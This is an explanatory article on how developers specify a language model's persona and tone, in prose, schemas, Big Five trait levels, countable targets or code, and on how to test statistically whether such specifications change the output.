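# Structured and free-text specification of a language model's persona and tone

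## What a persona specification is and the forms it takes

A persona specification describes, in words or numbers, the character a language model should present and how its text should sound. A bank might write one for a formal chatbot, a game studio for an innkeeper who holds a grudge, and a researcher for eight simulated customers with different temperaments. Some specifications are a single sentence, some run to many pages, and a few consist of five numbers.

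The persona consists of the character's traits, background, values and manner. Tone is how the text sounds, such as warm, blunt or hesitant, regardless of its content. For example, a company can refuse a refund kindly or curtly. Style is the wording that produces the tone, including sentence length, greetings, punctuation and hedges like "perhaps". A program can count many of these features.

In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) borrow the sociolinguistic view that a persona is a social type that emerges from repeated choices of wording, with no further character behind the words. Their anxious customer consists of hedges, apologies and self-blame, and their frustrated customer consists of bare commands and blame for the company.

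Designers also use "persona" in an older sense, for a fictitious user who stands in for a group of real ones. Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, collected 83 persona prompts from 27 research articles. Most of the articles used prompts to have a model describe an imaginary user, rather than to tell the model how to behave. Of the 150 attributes that the prompts mention, 78 are demographic, with age, name and occupation the most common. Personality comes up four times, tone of voice once and style once. Fourteen of the 27 articles required structured output, seven of them in JSON, a text format of named fields and values, but this was the format of the model's output, not of its instructions. The survey did not test how the wording of a prompt affects the result, but it shows what such profiles tend to contain. Konnelly and colleagues point to the difficulty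 of giving a model such a profile as a role, since the model has to extrapolate from labels to a way of writing.

### How a model comes to follow a specification

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of documents, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text well requires modeling the people in it, because continuing a forum quarrel convincingly takes some grasp of how each party writes and what each wants. Training on prediction therefore leaves the model able to produce many characters.

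The prompt selects among the personas a model can produce. The model defines a probability distribution π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) over possible replies y, given the preceding text x, where θ stands for the weights, the numbers set by training. Changing x changes which replies are likely. If x describes a patient shop assistant, patient replies become more probable because the training documents usually continue that way, not because the model is obeying an instruction. Marks and colleagues recount that early assistants worked this way. Researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the model continued in the same style.

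Developers then train the model further on dialogues, rewarding the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues see this stage as refining one particular character, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Most chat systems divide the prompt into a system prompt, which the developer writes and the user usually does not see, and a part the user writes, so that x = [x<sub>sys</sub>, x<sub>user</sub>]. The persona normally goes in the system prompt.

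Coming first does not give the system prompt priority. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, had a stronger model score the replies of five open models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, once for compliance with the system prompt and once for usefulness to the user. Where the two instructions conflicted, compliance before any extra training lay between 0.56 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where they agreed it was scarcely better, at 0.59 to 0.68. The remedy in *HIPO* is to train for usefulness under a constraint:

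maximise J<sub>user</sub>(θ) subject to J<sub>sys</sub>(θ) ≥ 0.7

Here J<sub>user</sub> is the average usefulness score, less a penalty for straying too far from the original model, and J<sub>sys</sub> is the average compliance score. A multiplier sets how much compliance counts in each training step. It grows while compliance is below 0.7 and shrinks once compliance is above that. Compliance on the conflicting requests rose to between 0.68 and 0.70, and the largest model's usefulness rose from 0.27 to 0.72. When training rewarded compliance alone, one model reached 0.85 on the system prompt, but its usefulness fell from 0.35 to 0.21. These models are small, and the figures may not hold for the largest commercial ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which reviews earlier benchmarks, also concludes that it is hard to make models robustly prioritize the system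 prompt without additional training, and that telling them in the prompt which instructions rank higher helps little.

### Form and channel

Specifying a persona involves two choices that people often conflate. The first is its form, which can be prose, a schema with named fields, trait levels, observable targets that a program can count, or executable rules. The second is how it reaches the model. The author can put it in the prompt, train it into the weights (fine-tuning), or modify the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it writes.

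Prose specifications can be used outside prompts, and numerical ones can be used within them. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long prose document about how its models should behave, including their tone, and the company uses it in both training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its main readers are people, and it describes the desired behaviour without fixing how training should produce it. Anthropic presents the constitution of its model Claude, also written in prose, as a step towards designing the character that training aims for. Prose can also be the training text. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that trained a model on many paraphrases of "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When later told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had been given no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so.

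Numbers can also be written into an ordinary prompt. Konnelly and colleagues gave their simulated anxious customer a certainty of 2 and an emotional intensity of 6, as text, in the instructions. In the activation channel, a specification consists of a direction and a strength. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers added an internal feature associated with sarcasm and got sarcastic replies. An experiment that compares a prose prompt with a model fine-tuned on trait scores therefore changes both the form and the channel, so its result cannot be attributed to either one alone.

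An undated OpenAI developer guide, with examples run on GPT-5.2, illustrates the simplest pairing, prose in the prompt. The SOUL.md files that some agent software loads are another example. The guide defines personality as the style and tone of the replies and prints four prompts of about a hundred words each, called Professional, Efficient, Fact-Based and Exploratory, which resemble the presets in ChatGPT. It advises developers to start with something minimal, test it, and keep task logic out. The Fact-Based prompt departs slightly from this advice because it also includes instructions to cite web sources and ask for clarification, which concern the model's actions rather than its style.

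The guide gives little evidence for OpenAI's claim that such prompts steer tone reliably. It prints one reply for each prompt and none from the same model without the prompt, so readers can't tell how much the prompt changed. Three of the four prompts exempt requested documents such as emails from the personality, yet the sample for Professional is an email about travel expenses. The sample for Efficient, whose prompt calls for concision, is a shopping list for tomato soup with eighteen entries, ten of them marked optional, though the list might have been longer without the prompt.

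### One persona in five forms

Suppose an internet provider wants a support assistant that is warm and brief. In prose, the developer might write:

> You help customers of a home internet provider. Most of them write because something has broken, so be warm, and show that you understand the problem before you offer a fix. Keep your replies short, because many customers are reading on a phone with no connection at home. If someone is angry, skip the pleasantries and go straight to the fix.

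This gives the reasons for both qualities and an exception to one. A model can apply a reason to cases the developer never thought of, such as a customer who writes from an office and has time to read. The paragraph does not specify what length counts as short or how much acknowledgement counts as warm.

As a schema, the same persona becomes:

```
{
  "role": "support assistant, home internet provider",
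  "audience": "customers with a fault, often on a phone",
  "tone": "warm",
  "length": "brief",
  "if_customer_angry": "skip pleasantries, give the remedy"
}
```

A colleague can now change "brief" to "detailed" without editing anything else, but "warm" and "brief" are as vague as before, and the schema leaves out the reasons for them. The developer could add a field for those reasons, but that would move the schema back toward prose.

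The next form needs a fixed list of traits, usually the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. Psychologists collected ratings of people on long lists of adjectives and repeatedly found five clusters of ratings that rise and fall together. The five traits are openness (curiosity and a taste for art and new ideas), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and talkativeness), agreeableness (sympathy and cooperation) and neuroticism (a readiness to worry or become upset). Each is a continuous scale, with most people near the middle, and a questionnaire measures a person's position by adding up how strongly they agree with statements such as "I start conversations". Each trait also divides into narrower facets. *CharacterGPT* (2024), a method for building role-playing characters out of stories, scores six facets of openness from 0 to 100. The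 human scores it uses for reference range from 44 for values to 100 for feelings, a spread that a single openness score would hide.

In trait levels, from 1 to 5, the support assistant might look like this:

```
openness 3   conscientiousness 4   extraversion 3
agreeableness 5   neuroticism 1
```

The trait scores omit the job, the customers and the exception for anger. High agreeableness partly captures warmth, but no trait corresponds to brevity. The closest is low extraversion, since extraverts talk more, but some questionnaires also count warmth as a facet of extraversion. Lowering that score to shorten the replies might therefore make them less warm too. The advantage for the developer is that the same scale applies to any character, so two personas can differ by exactly one step on one trait.

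Observable targets look like this:

```
words per reply      60 or fewer
naming the fault     once, in the first two sentences
apologies            1 or fewer
questions            1 or fewer
exclamation marks    0
```

The specification now defines brevity, and a short program can check most of its lines. It handles warmth less well. The reply "Your internet is down. Unplug the box for ten seconds." meets every target, but few customers would call it warm. The developer has replaced warmth with some of its usual signs and has to hope that the model supplies the rest.

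The last form is code that runs alongside the model:

```
if check(message, "Does the customer report a fault?"):
    add("Name the fault in the first sentence.")
if check(message, "Is the customer angry?"):
    add("Put the remedy in the first sentence.")
if word_count(reply) > 60:
    reply = shorten(reply)
```

The pattern comes from research on fictional characters. *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of a profile that says "x is always brave against all kinds of challenges". In code, this becomes a test for whether the scene contains a challenge, followed by the instruction "brave" if it does. A language model performs the test and answers true, false or unknown. The program then determines whether the trait applies, but the model still determines what bravery looks like in the scene. The code in the support example also exposes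 a conflict, because a customer who is angry about a fault triggers the first two rules, which call for different things in the same sentence. The prose version resolved this with "go straight to the remedy", whereas the code needs the developer to add an order of precedence.

### Three senses of "structured"

The last four of these forms are all "structured", but the word has three senses. It can mean that the author puts the content under headings or in fields, that the specification uses a fixed vocabulary with levels, as in the Big Five scores, or that someone can check the content against the output, as with a limit of sixty words. A specification can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, "Use at most sixty words and no exclamation marks" is plain prose, but it is easy to check whether an output follows it. The JSON above is organized into fields, but its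 content is almost impossible to check.

Studies of "structure" usually test only one sense of the word. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested layout by rewriting 28-field character profiles as prose with the same facts, and found little difference in role-play quality. *PersonaFactory* (2026), which rewrites users' requests in the style of synthetic people, included a similar comparison with facts and length matched, and its judges showed no preference on style.

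Konnelly and colleagues tested the content of a specification rather than its layout. They described each of eight customers in two JSON versions. The baseline includes levels, such as "High" for formality. The other version differs mainly in giving target rates for features like hedging and politeness, along with commands about what to do and avoid. It improved both the match to the specification and the separation between personas for six of the ten models. Because both versions are JSON, this is evidence for concrete instructions about wording, not for braces and field names. Likewise, the null result on layout is not evidence against measurable targets.

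The problem with the second sense is that a model may not keep the levels as distinct in its text as they are in the specification. *PsyPlay* (2025), a role-playing system, writes trait intensity into the prompt as "a bit", "very" or "extremely", and its characters portrayed the assigned personality markedly less well at "a bit" than at the two higher levels.

### The case for prose and the case for structure

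Those who favour prose point out that a good description of a character includes reasons, exceptions and priorities that lists tend to omit. OpenAI takes a similar view of its Model Spec and does not expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters in a model's behaviour, because dispositions such as communicating uncertainty well depend on context. The Model Spec also makes distinctions that would be awkward to express as levels. For example, a model may adjust its tone to hints in the conversation but should change its factual stance only when a user explicitly asks. However, OpenAI concedes that tone and style can be hard to convey in prose, so the document uses sample replies to show them.

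Structure is useful partly because it makes a persona easier to maintain. A team can edit one field, combine the job from one persona with the manner of another, and see what changed between two versions. These benefits hold even if the model writes the same text either way, but free text can offer them too. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec in named sections, and its *Model Release Notes* list the changes it made to the spec in August 2026, including a new section on being clear about capabilities.

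Testing is the stronger part of the argument, and it relies mostly on the third sense of "structured". A developer can quickly check whether a response has the sixty words they asked for, but if they asked for "brief" they must first decide what that meant. OpenAI also says that explicit policies reduce variation across similar prompts and give evaluators something to measure. For executable rules, *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing* (2025) reports better consistency than ordinary prompting and strong results even with small models, as one would expect if the program handles part of the interpretation.

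In *Mapping Personas to Text Transformations*, a 2026 workshop paper, Sillano, De Russis and colleagues want structure for accountability. They object that an instruction such as "adapt for an expert" is a black box because the writer cannot see which trait caused which edit. They propose breaking the rewrite into named steps, each tied to one attribute of the persona. They demonstrate this on a sentence about the second law of thermodynamics. The first step simplifies the wording for a persona with no knowledge of physics, and here the model changed "isolated system" to "closed system". This is wrong because a closed system in physics can still lose heat, and its entropy can then fall. Four further steps left the error in place, including one meant to restore technical precision. Because each step is recorded, a reader can trace the error to one substitution and undo it, which would be harder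 if the model had made all the changes at once. Sillano and colleagues have not yet validated their proposed mappings from traits to edits with real users.

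## How to test whether a specification changes the output

The developer of a support assistant can test whether a specification changes the output by keeping the model, its settings and the customers' messages fixed, changing only the specification, and comparing the replies. The comparison needs to include replies generated without the specification, because most chat models are warm anyway, and a warm reply from a model with a "be warm" prompt is weak evidence that the prompt had an effect.

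### The basic comparison

Models choose their words partly at random, so two replies to one message differ even when nothing else does. The developer therefore collects several replies to each message under each condition and picks a numerical feature f, such as hedges per hundred words. With n messages, the average effect of the specification is

Δ = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ f̄<sub>i</sub>(with) − f̄<sub>i</sub>(without) ]

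where f̄<sub>i</sub> is the mean of the feature over the repeated replies to message i. Suppose one message draws 1.0 hedges per hundred words without the specification and 2.5 with it, and another draws 3.0 and 3.5. The differences are 1.5 and 0.5, so Δ is 1.0. Subtracting message by message matters because a vague complaint invites more hedging than a password reset under any prompt, and that variation could otherwise swamp the effect.

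A bootstrap gives the margin of error for Δ. A program draws n messages at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputes Δ. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program has to draw each message with all its replies, because ten replies to one customer are little evidence about replies to the next. Meng and Chen (2026) used 10,000 draws to test *PsyAgent*, a system that gives models structured personality profiles. They drew whole target profiles and kept each profile's results with and without the system together. The interval applies only to the models and wordings tested.

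Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran this comparison on real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as "as a data scientist". They wrote each request with and without the role, discarded requests whose role-free version still hinted at the role or made no sense, and gave both versions to eight models. Only the first replies are strictly comparable, because a simulated user then responds to what the model wrote and the two conversations diverge. Later differences mix the persona's direct effect with the effect of a different conversation. Developers who test with simulated customers face the same problem.

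Length also complicates the comparison. Replies with a role were longer, and longer replies have more room for expertise. Among the Qwen models in the study, the role raised expert depth by 0.97 points on a five-point scale overall, but by only 0.46 among pairs of similar length. The larger figure is the role's total effect, since the role caused the extra length, while 0.46 is a rough estimate of the effect if length stayed the same.

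### Controls

"No persona" can mean an empty system prompt or the generic one the product would otherwise use. A developer deciding whether to ship a specification should compare it with the prompt it would replace, and should measure how much the output changes when any text is added, regardless of what it says.

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) measured how texts in the prompt change a model's preferences, though not its tone. Ten models answered 110 either-or questions several times under a generic prompt, then again after reading various texts. The similarity score is one minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 1 if a model picks every option as often as before.

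| What the model read | Similarity to its own baseline |
|---|---|
| The same generic prompt, sampled afresh | 0.979 |
| No system prompt | 0.960 |
| Prose about ocean currents | 0.954 |
| Prose about everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| Another model's description of itself | 0.926 |
| Its own description of itself | 0.918 |

Two runs under identical conditions had a similarity of 0.979, so that is the right baseline, not 1. A model's own description of itself lowered the similarity by 0.061 from that baseline. Unrelated prose of about the same length lowered it by 0.025 or 0.036, depending on the text, and someone comparing only the outputs before and after adding the description would have attributed that part of the drop to its content. The description clearly lowered similarity more than the prose about ocean currents did, but the interval for its additional effect over the prose about everyday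 scenes narrowly included zero.

*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) applied a similar control to simulated financial agents. In one condition, the agent saw its mandate, the instructions that defined its persona, only at the start. In a second, it also saw regulatory boilerplate at every step. In a third, it saw the mandate again at every step instead of the boilerplate, which had been matched to the mandate in length and position. The boilerplate had a small but detectable effect on behaviour (p = 0.041). The estimated probability that the agent showed the intended persona was 66.5% with the mandate only at the start, 62.7% with boilerplate and 87.3% with the repeated mandate. Repeating the mandate also moved behaviour in opposite directions for different personas, so an average over all personas would have hidden much of the effect.

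A reversed persona is a stricter control than filler. The developer writes a cold version of the warm prompt, with the same length, layout and number of commands. If both versions make replies warmer, the model is reacting to something they share, perhaps the mere mention of tone. The two versions may also change the output by different amounts, because a model trained to be polite may follow the warm one more closely than the cold one.

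Including one instruction that is almost certain to work helps show whether the test can detect a change. Babu and colleagues found that models did not start making choices like another model's after reading that model's description of itself. They then listed the other model's actual answers in the prompt, and similarity to it rose to between 0.955 and 0.960. The prompt could evidently change the choices, so the descriptions were the problem. For the support assistant, an instruction to end every reply with "Regards" would serve the same purpose.

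### What counts as an effect

A developer needs separate measures for whether the output changed, whether it changed in the direction requested, whether it changed by the right amount, and whether anything else changed. When Babu and colleagues' models read another model's description, the probability of choosing a given option moved by 0.119 on average, compared with 0.094 after unrelated prose and 0.044 between two baseline runs. The output had changed, but in 15 of 20 pairings the model that read the description ended up further from the model described than it had started.

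With several personas, the developer can also ask whether texts written under the same persona resemble each other more than texts written under different ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen same-persona pair is more similar than a randomly chosen different-persona pair:

AUC = (pairings in which the same-persona pair scores higher + half the ties) / (all pairings)

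Suppose two same-persona pairs have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and two different-persona pairs have 0.7 and 0.5. The 0.8 is higher than both 0.7 and 0.5, while the 0.6 is higher than only 0.5. The same-persona pair is therefore more similar in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and chance would normally give 0.5.

To check that 0.75 reflects the personas, the developer can shuffle the persona labels among the texts and recompute the AUC. Konnelly and colleagues, who use the AUC on simulated customers, did this and got about 0.5. But 0.5 is probably the wrong reference for their design. Each persona went through the same five scenarios once, so two conversations by one persona never share a scenario, while one in five pairs from different personas does. Sharing a scenario makes conversations more alike, which would push the AUC below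 0.5 even if the personas had no effect. This may partly explain why some of their models scored between 0.40 and 0.48. Shuffling labels only among conversations about the same scenario would keep this imbalance and give the correct reference.

The AUC is blind to direction. If a model played the anxious customer as angry and the angry one as anxious, the score would stay the same. Kendall's tau checks direction by comparing the order of the specified levels with the order of the observed rates. Suppose four personas have specified hedging levels of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their replies contain 0.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 2.4 hedges per hundred words. Four personas make six pairs. In five of them the persona with the higher level also hedges more (concordant pairs). The exception is the pair with levels 1 and 2, where the rate falls from 1.2 to 0.9 (a discordant pair). So

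τ = (C − D) / (C + D) = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. When personas share a level, as eight personas on a four-level scale must, the variant tau-b allows for the ties:

τ<sub>b</sub> = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T<sub>s</sub>)(C + D + T<sub>o</sub>)]

Here T<sub>s</sub> counts pairs tied only in the specification, and T<sub>o</sub> counts pairs tied only in the output. Both versions range from −1, a complete reversal, to 1. Four personas are too few for a firm conclusion. Four of the 24 possible orders of four rates give a tau of 0.67 or more, so chance alone produces such a result one time in six.

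Tau also ignores the size of differences. Rates of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would score a perfect 1, although no reader would notice the difference. If the specification gives numerical targets, the average distance from them is a better test of proportion. Cosine similarity, which compares the shape of two profiles, can be high even when a model ignores the specification. If the targets for three traits are 90, 50 and 10, a model that scores 50 on all three has a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the target, while its average error is 27 points. In *PsyAgent*, the error fell for both of the main models, but cosine similarity rose for one and fell for the other.

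A developer can detect unrequested changes only by measuring features that the specification doesn't mention. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) treats a request as a movement in a space of features, and separates errors in the size of the requested change from changes to other features. If a user asks for two more points of formality and the rewrite adds one point of formality and one and a half of reading difficulty, the model has made half the requested change and a larger unrequested one. Unrequested changes were severe in every model tested. Ji and colleagues found that adding a role lowered strict compliance with fixed rules, such as "use no commas", by 17 to 30 points in all eight models.

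### Counts, questionnaires and classifiers

Counting words and other features takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but it misses any wording not on the list of things to count. A count of "perhaps" and "might", for example, misses "I could be wrong, but". A model can also produce the counted features mechanically, as Konnelly and colleagues saw when politeness became a repeated "Thank you so much!" Sillano and colleagues offer a table for choosing what to count, which links parts of a persona to edits in the text, for instance a reader's subject knowledge to the density of technical terms.

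Authorship-style similarity does not require choosing features. The method cuts each text into runs of two to four characters, gives rarer runs more weight, and compares the resulting profiles. It picks up spelling, punctuation and small function words, which differ between writers whatever the subject. But it needs a lot of text. Across the five customer-service agents in Konnelly and colleagues' study, average conversation length correlated at 0.79 with the AUC, so personas may look more distinct just because an agent had longer conversations with them.

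Researchers also have the model fill in a personality questionnaire in its persona. Meng and Chen call the resulting scores "protocol-specific proxies", and the scores can depend heavily on the protocol. Their scoring records a neutral answer when it cannot find a number in the reply, so a persona that makes the model ramble may look moderate. The order of the answer options can also affect the model's choice more than their content does. Babu and colleagues rejected Llama 3.1 8B because its choice changed with the order on 78% of questions, even though it nearly always answered in the right format. They also dropped 90 of 200 candidate questions as too unstable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) documents a further problem, which is that a model may not write the way it describes itself.

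A persona can lower a model's test score by changing how it formats its answers. Doudkin (2025), in *LLMs on Drugs*, gave GPT-5-mini one-sentence prompts about intoxication before 100 multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy was 45% without such a prompt and 10% with the alcohol prompt. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so lost knowledge alone cannot explain the 10%. The score fell mainly because the model stopped using the required answer format, and the scoring program counted those replies as wrong. Anyone comparing scores across personas should also report how many replies the program failed to read.

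Entailment classifiers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They can catch factual contradictions, such as "I've never had kids" when the profile describes a nurse with two children. They don't suit tone, because a warm sentence and a curt one can entail the same things. *PICON* (Kim, Im et al., 2026) questions persona agents at length and looks for contradictions, but excludes speaking style because people naturally change their manner with the setting. An agent that dodges every question never contradicts itself, so *PICON* scores agents by the harmonic mean of the share of questions answered and the share of answers free of contradiction. An agent that answers a tenth of the questions, all without contradiction, gets 0.18.

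Comparing a reply with a single reference answer is even less useful here, because a character can respond well to the same line in many ways. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words the reply and the reference share.

### LLM judges and human raters

Warmth is hard to count, so most developers will ask another model to score it. Konnelly and colleagues prefer counting, and cite a benchmark on which the best model judge reached 68.8% and people reached 90.8%. However, these figures don't measure what the comparison suggests.

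In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models two consecutive lines of dialogue from novels, screenplays or educational videos. The models were told who spoke the first line and had to pick the second speaker from four candidates, or five for the videos. They did not score role-play performances, but Zhou and colleagues regard identifying the speaker as a prerequisite for scoring them. The test kept only hard items, where Qwen-max gave the right answer a probability of 50% or less, which left about 28,600 of more than 110,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, picking the right speaker for 68.8% of items.

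Twenty volunteers each received 50 of the items that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had got wrong with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues consider this a conservative choice, because people would probably do even better on the full set. Even so, the 22-point gap compares people and models on different sets of questions. At least one label also looks doubtful. In an example from *A Storm of Swords*, the answer marked as correct is Tywin Lannister, but the accompanying explanation supports his son Tyrion.

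Many of the errors come from wrong inferences about people and plots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an 85% probability that Ron Weasley was the speaker of a line that mentions "Mr. Weasley", though Ron would have said "Dad". Judging whether a support reply sounds warm doesn't require that kind of inference, and the models tested date from mid-2025 or before. *PersonaEval* is therefore weak evidence about how well a current model can score tone, though it is good evidence that role-play judges needed checking at the time.

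Studies that compare AI judges with human raters give very mixed results. In *PERSONA* (2026), two AI judges correlated at 0.91 on average with three experts who rated how strongly 200 replies expressed a trait. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1 correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with two annotators, close to the 0.88 between the annotators themselves. For individual replies, however, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports correlations from 0.60 for guardedness down to 0.14 for deference.

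Part of the explanation is probably how far apart the replies are. *PERSONA* chose replies that cover the whole range of each trait, and almost any judge can tell an extreme extravert from an extreme introvert. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) separates easy comparisons from hard ones, and a developer who has changed two sentences of a prompt usually faces a hard one. With a single overall score, a Llama judge had an AUC of 0.74 on the easy set and 0.58 on the hard set, not far above chance. Scoring the task, the stance or the style separately raised the AUC on the hard set to between 0.71 and 0.76.

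Tone may be the hardest quality for a judge to score reliably. Ji and colleagues had three people score 100 pairs of replies using the judge's checklists. The rank correlation between judge and human scores was 0.84 to 0.89 for expert depth, but only 0.37 to 0.48 for register (whether the tone and vocabulary suit the task). The people also agreed poorly with one another about register, so the judge is not the only cause of the low correlation. The study scored style only in the replies with a role, so it cannot show whether the role changed the register.

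The result also depends on which model judges the output. *PersonaArena* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.669, compared with 0.330 for DeepSeek-R1. A panel of models that debated its scores reached 0.683, only slightly higher than Qwen3-32B alone. When Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs, all four rated the procedures in the replies as more complete with a role. Qwen and Gemini also rated factual correctness slightly higher with a role, while GPT and Claude rated it lower.

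Asking the same judge again doesn't settle such a dispute, because a judge can be consistent and still useless, for example by giving every reply a 4. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore compares repeated scores from two small models with each other and, separately, with the ratings of nine people. Averaging over many replies reduces random error but not a bias that all the scores share. In the 25-model study, judges and people agreed much better on each model's average than on single replies.

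Human raters are biased too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. When its researchers validated their own judge, the human raters could not see the model's identity, the description given to the user or the judge's scores. The researchers treat the agreement between people as the practical ceiling for a judge. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that overall preference scores barely change when a persona makes replies more specialized, wordier or harder to read, so raters should score each quality separately.

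### A protocol for developers

A developer could test the support assistant as follows.

1. Before running anything, write down which features should change, in which direction and by how much, and which should stay the same. Here replies should get shorter and warmer, and the advice should stay correct.
2. Collect about 100 real customer messages, including angry ones. Use other messages for adjusting the prompt.
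3. Prepare five conditions: the generic prompt, the generic prompt again with fresh samples, the generic prompt plus irrelevant text as long as the specification, the specification, and its reversal.
4. Collect four replies to each message in each condition, with the settings that the product will use. If the specification has to work on more than one model, test at least three from different companies.
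5. Count whatever a program can count. For the rest, use a judge from a different model family than the one under test, with a separate question for each quality and no labels on the replies.
6. Have two people score 50 of the same replies blind. If the judge agrees with them much less than they agree with each other, discard its scores.
7. Compute Δ for the specification against the generic prompt, the irrelevant text and the reversal, with bootstrap intervals over messages. Report unreadable replies for each condition.
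8. Read a sample of the replies, since a count cannot show that every one of them opens with the same apology.

With three models this comes to 6,000 replies. Whether 100 messages are enough depends on how much the effect varies from one message to the next. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, the number of messages should be about

n ≈ 8 (s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the per-message differences, which a trial run can estimate. If replies get shorter by an amount that varies with a standard deviation of 12 words, 72 messages are enough to detect an average cut of 4 words, but a cut of 2 words takes 288. More replies per message help less, because they reduce only the random variation within a message and not the differences between customers.

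Testing several sizes of one model doesn't show whether a result holds for other model families. Ji and colleagues found that adding a role raised expert depth by 18 to 20 points on a percentage scale in all four Qwen models they tested, which ranged from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters. The gain was only 1 point in Llama 3.3 70B, and there was none in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

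## Trait levels, questionnaire answers and generated text

Using a trait level, such as the support assistant's agreeableness of 5, requires turning it into input that a model can use and then checking whether the output changed by the intended amount. Most researchers have checked with a personality questionnaire because its scores are on the same kind of scale as the trait level, although a model's answers can indicate a different level than its writing does.

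### Turning a level into words

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, started from a list of 70 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had tied to the Big Five through ratings of people. A psychometrician added more where a facet had too few, which brought the list to 104, in pairs of opposites such as silent and talkative. Graded qualifiers then turn each pair into nine levels:

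```
1  extremely silent
2  very silent
3  silent
4  a bit silent
5  neither silent nor talkative
6  a bit talkative
7  talkative
8  very talkative
9  extremely talkative
```

A prompt applies one qualifier to a set of adjectives for the trait. For example, at level 4 of extraversion the character is a bit introverted, a bit silent and a bit timid. The prompt also includes a short biography, with details like a fondness for gardening, and an instruction to respond in a way that matches the description. *SAC* (2025) takes a similar approach with sixteen traits instead of five, on the grounds that the Big Five are too coarse.

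Serapio-García and colleagues tested only models from Google's PaLM family in their first preprint. A later version covers 18 models from Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, up to GPT-4o. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

### Reliability and validity of the answers

Before setting any trait, the researchers tested whether the models' questionnaire answers were consistent enough to be meaningful. They used mainly the 300-statement IPIP-NEO, along with the 44-statement Big Five Inventory (BFI). Each model rated every statement without access to its other answers. The researchers recorded the option on the answer scale to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the models did not write any text. They repeated this 1,250 times per model, once for each combination of 50 biographies,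 five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale. Each combination stands in for one human respondent.

One measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>² / s<sub>T</sub>²)

Here k is the number of statements about a trait, s<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of the answers to statement i across respondents, and s<sub>T</sub>² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If respondents who agree with "I start conversations" also tend to agree with "I am the life of the party", s<sub>T</sub>² is much larger than the sum of the s<sub>i</sub>², and alpha approaches 1. If the answers are unrelated, alpha is near 0. Llama 2 70B, a base model trained only to predict text, had alphas between −0.63 and 0.07. Its chat version had alphas between 0.81 and 0.93, and GPT-4o had alphas between 0.95 and 0.97.

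A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers made three further checks. First, scores for the same trait should agree across the two questionnaires (convergent validity). The average correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for Mistral 7B Instruct and about zero for the Llama 2 base models. Second, scores for different traits should agree much less, by a margin of at least 0.40 (discriminant validity). GPT-4o's margin was 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's was only 0.28 because its scores for different traits correlated at 0.55 on average. Third, scores should relate to other tests as they do in people (criterion validity). For example, more agreeable respondents should report less aggression. Larger models with instruction training mostly passed this check, and most base models failed.

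### Setting one trait, then all five

The researchers next gave twelve models the IPIP-NEO again, setting one trait at a time to each of its nine levels, in 2,250 prompts per model. In eleven of the models, the level and the score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. GPT-4o's median extraversion rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Because rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, Mistral 7B Instruct also reached 0.80 for extraversion, even though its median rose only from 2.32 to 3.10.

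In a harder test, the prompt set all five traits at once, each to "extremely high" or "extremely low". The spreads below are the differences between the median scores at the highest and lowest levels, averaged over the five traits. The largest possible spread is 4.

| Model | One trait set | All five set |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 |
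| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 |

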